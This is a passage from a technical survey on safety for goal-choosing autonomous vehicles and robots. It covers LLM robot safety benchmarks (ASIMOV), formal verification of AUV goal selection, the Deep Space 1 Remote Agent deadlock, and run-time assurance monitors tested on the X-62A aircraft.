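Designers can also limit what the model may ask the robot to do. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the Astribot S1 robot has a fixed list of tools, including picking up an object, opening a drawer and moving its base. Each base movement can cover 3 to 80 centimetres or turn the robot 3 to 30 degrees. A separate program starts the evaluation of each run, so the model cannot skip it.

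These limits apply to each command separately, so a robot can still travel eight metres in ten moves of 80 centimetres. The tool for picking up objects accepts any text description, including "kitchen knife" as well as "orange juice". A list of tools restricts the kinds of movement a robot can make, but whether a movement is safe may depend on what the robot is holding.

#### Two drives on Mars

JPL announced in January 2026 that the Perseverance rover had completed two drives in December 2025 along routes planned by a vision-language model. The drives covered roughly 200 and 250 metres. The model used orbital images and terrain data to place waypoints, a job that human planners normally do. Engineers tested the commands on a simulated copy of the rover before sending them to Mars.

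People decided where the rover should go, so the drives are evidence that a language model can plan routes, not that it can choose goals. Planning on Earth also let the engineers inspect a whole route before the rover moved, whereas an AUV that changes its goal under water cannot wait for such a review. Two successful drives are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

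Researchers cannot safely test hundreds of dangerous instructions on a real robot, so a team at Google DeepMind built sets of questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark. It tests semantic safety, meaning the many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

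Some questions came from hospital injury reports, which a model rewrote as situations with safe and unsafe actions. One question is whether it is undesirable for a man slicing carrots on a mandoline to forget the guard. Others used ordinary pictures of homes and offices to which an image generator had added a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot. The researchers compared the model's answers with people's judgements.

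Sermanet and colleagues also generated constitutions from the pictures. For each hazardous scene, a model wrote a rule that would prevent the harm, and the researchers combined these rules into longer documents. Another process repeatedly searched for a case in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule. For one generated constitution, amendment raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result was 84.3% agreement, higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

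Amending a rule may also make it harder to check. Applied literally, Asimov's first law could stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the amendment process added the idea of minimising harm. The new rule works better for surgery, but applying it requires predicting how much harm each choice would cause.

#### From text to video and physical limits

ASIMOV-2.0 added video and questions about a particular robot's limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models available in September 2025 on this benchmark. The text part has 319 scenarios, the video part has 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds, and the physical part has 164 pairs of an image and a constraint. In a typical physical question, the prompt gives the robot's lifting limit, such as 20 kilograms, and the model has to point to the objects the robot may pick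 up.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Text: identify the most likely injury from four options | 92.3%, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Text: judge whether the injury would be severe | 88.7%, average of the same models |
| Text: judge how an action changes the risk | 74%, best models |
| Text: judge the severity after the action | 66%, best models |
| Video: find the last moment to intervene, within half a second | 56%, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
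| Images: obey a stated physical constraint | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were better at recognising a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it, and a robot that sets goals needs to make such predictions. Recognition was 27% less accurate in video than in text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% less accurate for GPT-5. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse. Giving a model more time to reason improved its results, but a robot doesn't always have that time.

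Every picture contained at least one forbidden object, and pointing to a single one counted as a violation even if all the model's other points were correct. But a model that pointed to nothing would have had a violation rate of zero, so a low rate does not by itself mean that a robot is useful.

Hansen and Xu report that the newer ER 2 is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. Parada also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to testing goal choice. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. However, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Ask-to-Clarify* that most robots with VLAs carry out ambiguous instructions without asking what they mean.

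### Three ways a task can go wrong

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring a cup of tea to the table. The robot could fail to notice a child sitting there. It could notice the child but adopt the unsafe goal of handing the child the hot cup. Or it could choose the safe goal of taking the cup to an adult, but spill the tea on the way.

| Failure | Text benchmark | Image or video benchmark | Physical trial |
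|---|---|---|---|
| Misread scene | Cannot detect it, because the text supplies the facts | Can detect it in the scenes shown | Can detect it with the robot's own camera, lighting and movement |
| Unsafe goal | Can detect it | Can detect it, but may confuse it with a misread scene | Can detect it if the trial includes such a choice |
| Safe goal carried out unsafely | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it from questions about goals | Can detect it |

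In the physical-constraint test, the first two failures can look the same. If a model points to a box that is too heavy, it may have misjudged the weight or ignored the limit. A second question about the weight would show which happened, so the engineer would know whether to improve the model's perception or its rules.

AutoRT's filter worked from text, so some misread scenes would have passed it unnoticed. Ahn and colleagues mention that models can describe objects that are not there and that the robot's movement can blur images. If the description omitted a person, the filter could not apply any rule about people. This is the same weakness as the false ping on an AUV, but a free description can be wrong in far more ways than a list of fixed facts.

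The third failure is common with current robots. *Gemini Robotics 2*, an analysis of Google DeepMind's figures by the software company eesel AI, puts a multi-fingered hand's average success rate on five tasks at about 45%. The rates varied widely across the tasks, which included unscrewing, sealing a bag and using a dustpan. Most failures at such tasks do no harm, but a failure rate doesn't separate them from the harmful ones, so an unsealed bag counts the same as a cup of boiling water dropped on someone's foot.

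A person may also walk into the robot's path after it has chosen a safe goal. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work after the area was clear. Timing matters as much as recognition. The model's average error on the coffee-pouring type of test was 0.96 seconds. If it detected a person that late, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would have come 1.3 metres closer.

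In the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use ER 2 in healthcare, transportation or other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which would include the loss of an AUV.

### Does broad knowledge help with unlisted hazards?

Unlike a GDA agent's event model, a language model isn't limited to a fixed list of causes. Its training text probably covers motor failures, oil plumes and fish that attach themselves to hulls, and it can suggest any of these without an engineer adding them. The ASIMOV text scores support this argument, because the three large models identified over 90% of injuries drawn from a wide range of real accidents. Sermanet and colleagues also found that rules generated only from pictures of homes and offices improved performance on the injury questions, so the rules were useful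 beyond those scenes.

This evidence is weaker for vehicles for two reasons. First, although the accidents were new to the engineers' lists, they had happened often enough to reach hospital records, and similar ones probably appear in the models' training data. Second, Jindal and colleagues removed questions on which people disagreed, which makes the scores more reliable but excludes many of the doubtful cases in which a robot would most need good judgement. A closer test for an AUV would give a model the sensor records of the damaged gliders, without the pilots' notes, and count how often it identified the shark strike or the bent wing.

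A language model also has to use hazard information when it selects the robot's actions. It may contain the information that a heavy box can fall and still output a plan to lift it. In the physical-constraint test, the designers stated the hazard in the prompt, and every model still violated the constraint in more than a third of cases.

The main argument against using language models as a source of goals is that their choices are hard to predict. For the Iver2, an engineer can read the rules and work out which goal follows from a given set of facts. A language model's choice depends on the wording of the prompt, the description of the scene and the version of the model, and it may vary between runs. Replacing the model can change the robot's choices even if the constitution stays the same, so the team has to repeat its tests.

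Supporters can answer that a short rulebook lets people predict what the agent will do, but not whether that will suit the situation. The rule that made the Cruise taxi pull over was easy to read, but pulling over was the wrong response. Sermanet and colleagues argue that written constitutions keep some of the advantage of rules, because people can inspect and edit them and a model can cite the entry behind a refusal. Constitutions also give models with different knowledge a common standard. But AutoRT's errors show that people can't tell whether a model will follow a rule just by inspecting the rule.

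A compromise is to let the model suggest causes and objections freely but choose its response from a fixed list, as VoLo's agent does with its three options. The model could then recognise an oil plume that no engineer had listed, and the engineers would still know every way the vehicle might respond. This helps only when a listed response suits the hazard, and none of the emergency actions on Tethys suited its shifted battery.

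For an indoor robot, the list can include stopping and asking for help, which is usually safe and means a false alarm has minor consequences. An AUV has no equally safe default. If it stops its propeller, it may drift into a shipping lane, and if it surfaces to ask for help, it may come up beneath a boat.

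## Proving properties of goal selection before deployment

An AUV under water cannot always ask for help or stop safely, so its engineers need to know before launch which goals it might choose. In 2018, Aha warned about the dangers of unconstrained goal reasoning and called for guarantees that an agent's changes of goal will fit its operator's intent, whether the operator is supervising it or out of contact. He added that this is hard to ensure where nobody can predict every situation, and harder if the agent learns during its mission. A proof about the agent at launch may no longer apply once the agent has added an event to its model.

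Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. Its most common form for autonomous vehicles is model checking, in which a program examines every state the model can reach and either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that violates it.

### How the number of missions grows

If an AUV surveys five areas in a fixed order and enters each at a fixed corner, engineers have one mission to check. If the agent chooses the order, there are 5! = 120 possible missions, and if it also chooses which of four corners to enter each area from, there are 120 × 4⁵ = 122,880.

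Interruptions multiply this number again. If each mission has 20 steps, and one of three events (a ping, a strong current or a new object) can interrupt up to two of them, the number of possible patterns is

1 + 20 × 3 + 190 × 3² = 1,771,

where 190 is the number of ways to choose two steps out of 20. That makes about 218 million missions, too many to simulate one by one.

A model checker has less to check because it examines states instead of missions, and many different missions pass through the same states. In this example, a state might record which areas are finished (32 combinations), the AUV's position (say 20 places), its battery charge (100 levels) and whether it believes a hostile vessel is near (two values). That gives 128,000 states. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the total, so ten more would raise it to about 131 million. Researchers call this growth state explosion,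 and it limits all the methods below.

### Checking goals and plans with GRAVITAS

Bride, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *GRAVITAS*, use a model checker to choose an AUV's goals as well as to verify them. The method has five steps:

1. Engineers describe the mission as a network of goals and tasks. They write each one as e = ⟨Eₑ, gₑ, τₑ⟩, where Eₑ contains its subtasks, gₑ is a condition and τₑ is its effect on the state. For a task, gₑ must hold before the task can start. For a goal, gₑ defines success.
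2. They translate the network into the language of a model checker called PAT.
3. PAT searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a state in which the mission's goal holds. That sequence becomes the plan.
4. If several sequences would work, PAT picks the one with the highest score, Λ, which adds rewards for completed goals and subtracts the energy used.
5. During the mission, the software checks the plan against new observations and searches again if the plan is no longer valid.

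Engineers can also use PAT to check whether the model ever permits a dangerous plan. They state the property in temporal logic, which describes how facts may change over time. For example,

□ (the AUV's position differs from every obstacle's position)

means that the condition in brackets holds in every state from now on. Bride and colleagues verified this property and two others for their example model. It generates no plan in which the AUV runs out of battery, and none in which it surfaces within three units of distance of a hostile vessel.

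Checking the model can also reveal that two goals conflict. Suppose the AUV has finished its survey and has to report, but no friendly vessel is within acoustic range. It would have to surface to use a satellite link, but it also has the goal of avoiding a nearby hostile vessel. PAT finds no sequence of actions that achieves both goals until the designers add a task for moving away first. For a larger set of goals, an algorithm repeatedly splits the set to isolate a minimal group that cannot be achieved together. The agent can run these checks during a mission, on combinations of goals that nobody examined before launch, if the goals and tasks are in its model.

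#### What the verified properties cover

In the published example, the obstacle property covers only the waypoints. A move changes the AUV's position from one waypoint to the next in a single step, so an obstacle between them would not violate the property. Other software then turns the waypoints into a smooth path, and Bride and colleagues leave verifying that translation outside the scope of their work.

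The condition for starting a move also shows how an error can enter a model. It requires the remaining energy to be at least the distance to the destination, but the move uses the distance multiplied by the energy needed per metre. If a metre takes more than one unit of energy, the AUV can start a move that it can't finish. The battery property passed, so the constant may have been one or less, or the tested code may have differed from the printed version. PAT would detect the mistake if someone chose a larger constant and checked whether the energy could fall below zero.

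The designers treat the AUV's return as a preference, with a reward far larger than all the survey rewards combined. They can also mark some positions as critical, which the plan must visit regardless of the score. If the battery can't cover both, the AUV will visit the critical positions and not return. A team that could not accept losing the vehicle would have to make its return a requirement too.

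#### Time to find a plan

Bride and colleagues measured planning times on the type of processor installed in a customised REMUS-100, a torpedo-shaped AUV. At the coarse level, PAT chose only the order of the survey areas. At the detailed level, it also chose where to enter and leave each one.

| Survey areas | Order only | Order, entry and exit | Distance travelled during detailed planning |
|---|---|---|---|
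| 2 | 0.005 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 0.2 metres |
| 3 | 0.01 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 5 metres |
| 4 | 0.03 seconds | 40 seconds | 60 metres |
| 5 | 0.16 seconds | 291 seconds | 436 metres |

The distances are based on the vehicle's cruising speed of 1.5 metres per second. Bride and colleagues consider the detailed level feasible only for fewer than three areas, although PAT took just over three seconds with three, the number used in their simulated mission. With five areas, a nearby vessel could travel far before PAT finished.

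They also suggest a way to use a faster planner that has no formal guarantee. The fast planner proposes a plan, and PAT follows that single sequence through the verified model, which takes much less time than searching through all possible sequences. If the model permits the plan, it has the same verified properties as one of PAT's own, although it may not be the best available. Otherwise, the fast planner has to propose another.

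#### A proof with the wrong energy rate

In the simulated mission, the AUV started with 60,000 units of energy and had three areas to survey. A strong opposing current could double its energy consumption. The first survey used 23,284 units, 62% more than the predicted 14,400. The software raised its estimate of consumption, calculated that the AUV could no longer complete all three surveys, and dropped the less valuable of the remaining two. The second survey then used 17,411 units, less than the newly predicted 27,216. The AUV finished its mission and reached the recovery point.

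Bride and colleagues point out that no human had reviewed the new plan, yet it was formally guaranteed to meet the mission's requirements. The guarantee depended on the estimated rate of battery consumption, which was too low for the first survey and too high for the second. At the first survey's actual rate, a plan that the model estimated would need 45,000 units would have needed about 73,000, more than the battery held. The AUV was safe because it replanned at the end of the survey, while it still had enough charge to return.

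### Building a controller from its specification

Engineers can also use synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller from the properties it must satisfy. Aha's group used synthesis in the Situated Decision Process, a design for teams of air and ground robots that respond to disasters. A mission manager selects goals and schedules tasks for the team. Each vehicle then carries out its task with a finite state automaton, a controller with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them.

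The specification has the form

φₑ → φₛ,

where φₑ describes what the environment may do and φₛ what the vehicle must do. Each part can contain starting conditions, rules that must always hold and conditions that must keep coming true. For a survey aircraft, φₑ might include the assumption that the fuel gauge is correct. φₛ might require the aircraft to turn back when fuel is low and otherwise to keep visiting its survey regions.

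The synthesis program treats this as a game. The environment makes any move that φₑ permits, and the vehicle has to reply with a move that keeps φₛ achievable. The program finds the states from which the vehicle can always reply successfully. If the starting state is one of them, the program outputs those replies as the automaton. If not, no controller can satisfy the specification, and the engineers have to change it.

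In the Situated Decision Process, such automata also contain contingency behaviours. A vehicle checks conditions such as its fuel level before pursuing a goal. If a condition fails, an aircraft may land or return to base to refuel.

The arrow in the formula means implication, so the formula is true whenever its first part, the environment assumption φₑ, is false. If the fuel gauge sticks at "full", φₑ is false, and the aircraft can run out of fuel without violating the specification.

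The guarantee also covers only how a vehicle carries out its goal. The mission manager, which is outside the automaton, selects the goal. If the manager sends an aircraft to survey the wrong building, the automaton will still control the aircraft correctly, but the flight will be useless.

#### The cost of more goals

According to Aha, synthesis time grows with the square of the number of goals, which makes the method impractical for large teams. The number of joint states is probably the greater obstacle, because quadratic growth alone would be manageable. If each vehicle can be in any of ten regions, two vehicles have 100 joint positions and six have a million.

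Aha's group made synthesis faster in a version called GRIM by assigning missions to vehicles first, which keeps each specification small. In the simulated test, two vehicles searched an airport and two office buildings for an important official. However, the proof does not cover how missions are assigned. A property that involves both vehicles, such as never leaving the airport unwatched, would need a separate check.

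### Proving what an agent does with its beliefs

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores what it believes, what it wants to achieve and what it has committed to doing. These correspond roughly to a GDA agent's facts, pending goals and selected goal. Because beliefs and goals are explicit in the program, engineers can specify properties of them and check whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs.

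Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed this approach for autonomous systems. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) uses MCAPL, a framework that can check programs in many BDI languages as long as a Java program can run them. The general method does not depend on MCAPL, since other model checkers exist for particular BDI languages.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents for this reason. AJPF, a model checker, can check agents written in the GWENDOLEN language by examining the same code that will run on the robot. Engineers do not need to write a separate model of the agent's decisions, which removes one source of error. The check takes place before the mission, so it does not slow the robot down. One suggested property is that the agent will eventually believe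 it has reached its destination. This property could hold even if the robot is lost, which shows the method's limit.

#### A small proof

Suppose an AUV's agent has four rules and acts on the first one that applies, the arrangement that Rizzo and colleagues use in their 2026 goal lifecycle:

1. If it believes a hostile vessel is near, it selects retreat.
2. If it believes the battery is low, it selects return.
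3. If it believes the survey is unfinished, it selects survey.
4. Otherwise it selects return.

The property to prove is

□ (B near → retreat),

where "B near" means that the agent believes a hostile vessel is near, and "retreat" means that this is the goal it selects when it has applied its rules. Three yes-or-no beliefs give eight combinations. "B near" is true in four of them, and in all four the agent reaches rule 1 first and selects retreat. In the other four, the property requires nothing. This completes the proof for these rules.

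If a designer swaps rules 1 and 2, the property fails. The model checker produces a counterexample in which the agent believes that a hostile vessel is near and the battery is low, and it selects return. The engineers then have to decide which response they want, a choice they might otherwise have made by accident. The launch point may lie beyond the hostile vessel, or the AUV may not have enough charge left to reach the safe point.

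#### A valid proof and a missed ping

Now suppose a hostile vessel comes within range and sends out a ping, but the AUV's classifier mistakes the ping for background noise. The agent does not believe a hostile vessel is near, so it continues the survey. The table shows all four combinations of belief and fact for an AUV with a charged battery and an unfinished survey.

| Hostile vessel near? | Agent believes it is near? | Selected goal | Does the proved property hold? | Result |
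|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Retreat | Yes | The AUV starts to escape |
| Yes | No | Survey | Yes | The AUV stays in danger |
| No | Yes | Retreat | Yes | The AUV interrupts its survey needlessly |
| No | No | Survey | Yes | The survey continues |

The property holds in every row, including the one in which the AUV may be lost. A proof that the vehicle escapes would need two further claims:

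- near → B near: whenever a hostile vessel is near, the agent comes to believe it in time.
- retreat → safe: whenever the agent selects retreat, the AUV reaches safety.

Both depend on the sea, the hardware and the other vessel, so engineers have to measure how often they fail. If the first fails with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, then for encounters with a hostile vessel

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂).

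With a 5% chance of missing the vessel and a 2% chance of a failed retreat, the AUV escapes at least 93% of the time. The proof shows that the rules add nothing to the remaining risk of at most 7%, but it cannot reduce that risk. Listening for longer may help, but not if a layer of warm water bends the sound away from the microphone the whole time.

Some model checkers can include such probabilities. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates a BDI agent into a model for PRISM, which calculates how likely an outcome is. The paper also proposes that the agent query this model during operation to compare the consequences of its choices. For the AUV, PRISM could calculate the chance of escape for different listening times, but it would need a realistic figure for how often pings are missed.

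### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, software called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL had developed the software together. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), it commanded the ion engine, a camera, navigation, the spacecraft's orientation and several power switches. People on the ground supplied broad goals, such as an hour of navigation work each day and at most 12 hours of thrust.

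The Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner chose and scheduled tasks to achieve the goals, and could reject low-priority goals that did not fit. The Executive broke these tasks into commands. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, worked out which component had failed, and suggested a repair. Livingstone's role was close to the detection and explanation steps of GDA, though people set the top-level goals.

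#### Five errors in 1997

Two years before the flight, a team at Ames checked part of the Executive with a model checker called SPIN. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the Executive ran many tasks at once. For example, a task that needed the camera on had to lock that condition so that another task could not turn the camera off. A background process checked for locked conditions that had unexpectedly failed.

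The team checked whether tasks always released their locks before ending, and whether

□ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed),

where ◇ means "eventually". So if the camera failed, every task that relied on it should eventually find out.

The team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model by hand, which took 12 person-weeks. Checking the model took about a week, with each run finishing within 20 seconds, and revealed five errors. Four violated one of the two properties, and the fifth made the program do some work twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them. Nobody had proved that the model preserved every error in the code, so the analysis could not show that the remaining code was correct.

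#### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday, 17 May. By about seven the next morning, it had failed to shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but two processes in the Executive were each waiting for the other. This is a deadlock, and it arose in the following way:

1. One process checked whether any new events had arrived, found none and decided to wait.
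2. Before it began to wait, the other process sent it an event.
3. The first process went to sleep without noticing the event.
4. The second process needed a signal from the first before it could continue, so it waited too.

The usual fix is to combine the check and the start of the wait into a single step that nothing can interrupt, but the programmers had not done this.

The error depended on exact timing, which made it hard to find by testing. Two processes with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each test run covers only one of them. The flight software had run for more than 300 hours on JPL's test equipment without this deadlock. A team member told the trade journalist John McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. That many clean runs would normally suggest a failure rate of at most about 0.1%, but this estimate assumes that the timing in space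 resembles the timing on the ground.

In 1997, SPIN had found the same error pattern in another part of the Executive. Programmers wrote the faulty code after that analysis had ended, so when Pecheur, a co-author of the analysis, says in his slides on the case that verification had found the bug two years earlier, this is true only of the pattern. Havelund and colleagues explain that they had set out to evaluate the method and did not have the resources to verify the whole Executive. A verification result covers only the code the team checked, so someone has to repeat the work when the code changes.

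An AUV's agent could have the same fault. If a ping arrived just after the agent checked its beliefs, the agent might go to sleep and miss the ping, even though the microphone and classifier both worked.

#### A weekend test and a second flight

After the deadlock, the Ames team found the cause within a weekend, without help from the people who had already diagnosed it. One group inspected the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second group received those lines with no hint about where the error might be, built a small model and found the deadlock with a tool called Java PathFinder.

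This was a fair test of speed, but the task was easier than searching the whole program before launch because the team knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The result suggests that model checking is good at confirming a suspicion quickly, but it is less useful for estimating how long a search would take without one.

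The flight team wrote a correction but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not had time to test it properly and thought the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Instead they designed a new six-hour mission, which ran on Friday, 21 May. The two flights together met all the experiment's objectives.

On the second flight, a message about the ion engine disappeared before it reached the Remote Agent, so the software's belief about the engine no longer matched the engine's real state. Bernard and colleagues report that the mismatch was harmless and that the cause was never established. For a proof about beliefs, this is the same problem as a missed ping, because even a fully verified Executive would have reasoned from the wrong engine state.

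### Using proof, simulation and trials together

The methods can complement one another. Engineers can simulate the counterexample with a hostile vessel and a low battery to see whether the AUV can still reach the safe point with that little charge, which the four rules do not express. If it can't, they need to add another rule and repeat the proof.

Trials can correct the numbers assumed in proofs and simulations. Testers of the Remote Agent's planner assumed that the spacecraft would turn within 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. With these longer turns, the planner could run out of time before finding a plan. The GALE gliders surfaced, on average, more than a kilometre from their predicted positions, so a proof that every dive ends inside a safety area would need a margin well above that average.

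A proof can also save time at sea. If it covers all eight combinations of beliefs in the AUV example, the team can use its trials to measure the rates of missed pings and failed retreats, which are needed for the escape calculation.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a model. For example, if the proof and the simulator both assume that a silent vessel has left, an agent that resumes its survey too early will pass both. Only a trial with a vessel that switches off its sonar and stays, or a person who questions the assumption, would reveal the mistake.

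#### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can have the vehicle check during the mission whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. They write each assumption as a quantity the vehicle can measure, with a limit. In the GRAVITAS simulation, the assumption was a rate of energy use, and the AUV replanned only at the end of each survey. A monitor that compared predicted and actual use after every tenth of a survey, with a tolerance of 20%, could have detected the extra consumption much earlier. If that consumption was spread evenly, the first comparison would have shown about 2,330 units against a prediction of 1,440.

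Lost messages need a different monitor. Bernard and colleagues note that sending the engine's status at regular intervals would have corrected the false belief at the next message. If the messages stopped, the software could at least mark its belief as out of date. The team knew about this weakness before the flight but considered a solution beyond the scope of the experiment.

A missed ping is harder to detect because it leaves the AUV no signal to check. The AUV can instead monitor whether conditions still allow reliable detection. If a team measured the 5% miss rate in quiet water, the AUV can measure background noise and stop relying on that rate when the noise exceeds the test level. It could also play a recorded ping through a small loudspeaker to confirm that the microphone and classifier still respond. Neither check would reveal a layer of water that bends distant sound away, so the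 designers would also need a temperature sensor and a rule relating its readings to sonar performance.

Once a monitor detects a broken assumption, the proof no longer holds for goals that depend on that assumption. The agent then needs a response that is safe without it, such as handing control to a simpler backup controller.

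## Limits enforced while the vehicle runs, and rules for approval

A backup controller helps only if it takes over while it can still avoid the danger. Run-time assurance is a method of designing that handover in which engineers put a simple, trusted monitor between a complex controller and the vehicle's motors. The monitor switches control to the backup before the vehicle crosses a safety limit. The complex controller can be a person, a neural network or a goal-driven agent.

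Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system only had to calculate that the aircraft would soon be too low to recover, not establish that the pilot was unconscious. Unlike a GDA agent, this kind of safeguard can act without first explaining a discrepancy.

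### When the backup has to take over

Many of these systems follow the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. A Simplex system has these elements:

- The untrusted controller carries out the mission but has no safety guarantee. On an AUV, it would include the goal reasoner and the planner.
- The trusted backup only has to keep the vehicle safe, and is simple enough to verify.
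- The safe set contains the states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the name "recovery region".
- The monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to leave the safe set.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over. Engineers have to design it separately for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out.

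A vehicle can be outside the safe set before it has broken any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 160 kilometres an hour, 60 centimetres from a wall. It has not hit the wall yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Calculating the whole safe set in advance is difficult for a vehicle with many variables. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this by predicting what would happen if the backup took over now. Let x be the vehicle's current state and φ(θ, x) its predicted state after θ seconds under the backup. The function h is at least zero while the vehicle is within its limits, and h_b is at least zero in states that the backup can maintain indefinitely. The monitor calculates

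h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(θ, x)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T }.

If h_I(x) is at least zero, x is in the safe set. The vehicle would then stay within its limits for the next T seconds and finish in a state where the backup can keep it safe.

#### Why the guarantee does not depend on the goal

Suppose the vehicle starts in the safe set. At each check, the monitor predicts where the agent's command would take the vehicle by the next check. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the backup takes over, and it can keep the vehicle in the safe set from any state in that set. Either way, the vehicle is still in the safe set at the next check, and the same argument applies at every check until the mission ends.

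This proof does not depend on the agent's goal, so the guarantee holds even if the agent misdetects a ping, explains it wrongly or learns a false event during the mission. Engineers can also replace the goal reasoner without repeating the proof, provided that the vehicle, the backup and the limits stay the same.

Testing alone can't show that a complex controller is safe enough. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* sets a less demanding target of one failure in 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks, and considers even that unreachable with current AI components.

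The quality of the goal reasoner still matters because the backup can fail. If it fails in one of every 1,000 takeovers, an agent that forces a takeover on every mission will face a backup failure about once in 1,000 missions, while one that forces a takeover every 100 missions will face one about once in 100,000.

### A stopping distance for an AUV

The argument above assumes that the monitor's predictions are correct. As an illustration, suppose an AUV approaches a harbour wall at 2 metres per second and its backup manoeuvre is to stop. The system takes 1.5 seconds to respond, and the AUV then slows at 0.2 metres per second squared. Before stopping, it travels

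2 × 1.5 + 2² / (2 × 0.2) = 3 + 10 = 13 metres,

which takes 1.5 + 2/0.2 = 11.5 seconds. In an ideal simulator, with still water and a perfect position estimate, an engineer could set the limit at 13 metres and the AUV would always stop in time.

At sea, the AUV may be 5 metres closer to the wall than estimated, so the limit would have to be 18 metres. A following current of 0.5 metres per second, which the simulator left out, would carry the AUV another 0.5 × 11.5 = 5.75 metres, raising the limit to about 24 metres.

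| Conditions | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the wall with a 13-metre limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal simulator | 13 metres | The AUV stops in time |
| 5-metre position error | 18 metres | 1.4 metres per second |
| Following current | 19 metres | 1.6 metres per second |
| Both | 24 metres | 2.1 metres per second |

With both errors, the AUV hits the wall slightly faster than its original speed through the water, because the current adds to its speed and it has braked for less than two seconds. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees do not hold when a real system differs significantly from its model.

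Even 24 metres is enough only for braking. The AUV stops relative to the water, but the current still carries it towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second, so ten more metres of margin would last only 20 seconds. Lying still in this current is therefore not a state that the backup can maintain. The AUV needs a different backup manoeuvre, such as turning and driving away from the wall.

A larger margin also keeps the AUV from surveying near the wall. One solution is to vary the limit with speed. At 1 metre per second, with the same position error and current, the AUV needs only about 12 metres. A fixed limit would have to suit the highest speed, so it would keep a slow vehicle unnecessarily far away.

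In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) note that existing runtime assurance designs tend to be too conservative and can, in principle, still allow safety violations. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find a switching rule that keeps the untrusted controller in use for longer.

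### Flight tests on the X-62A

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their system, Guardrails, on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing autonomy software. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

Guardrails blends the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly:

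command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command,

with λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I)). Well inside the safe set, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the boundary it is 1 and the backup has control. The constant β determines how near the boundary the change takes place.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g (multiples of the force of gravity) | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured force exceeded them by fractions of a g |
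| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but moved up and down slightly near the limits |
| Geofence, a boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
| Geofence, altitude floor and g limits together | Made several attempts in ten minutes | Geofence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

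The team ran 14 test points over five flights and counted them all as successes. By the formula used for the Iver2 trials, 14 successes give a 95% upper bound of 19% on the failure rate. However, these tests were harsher than ordinary flights because the pilot was trying to cause a failure.

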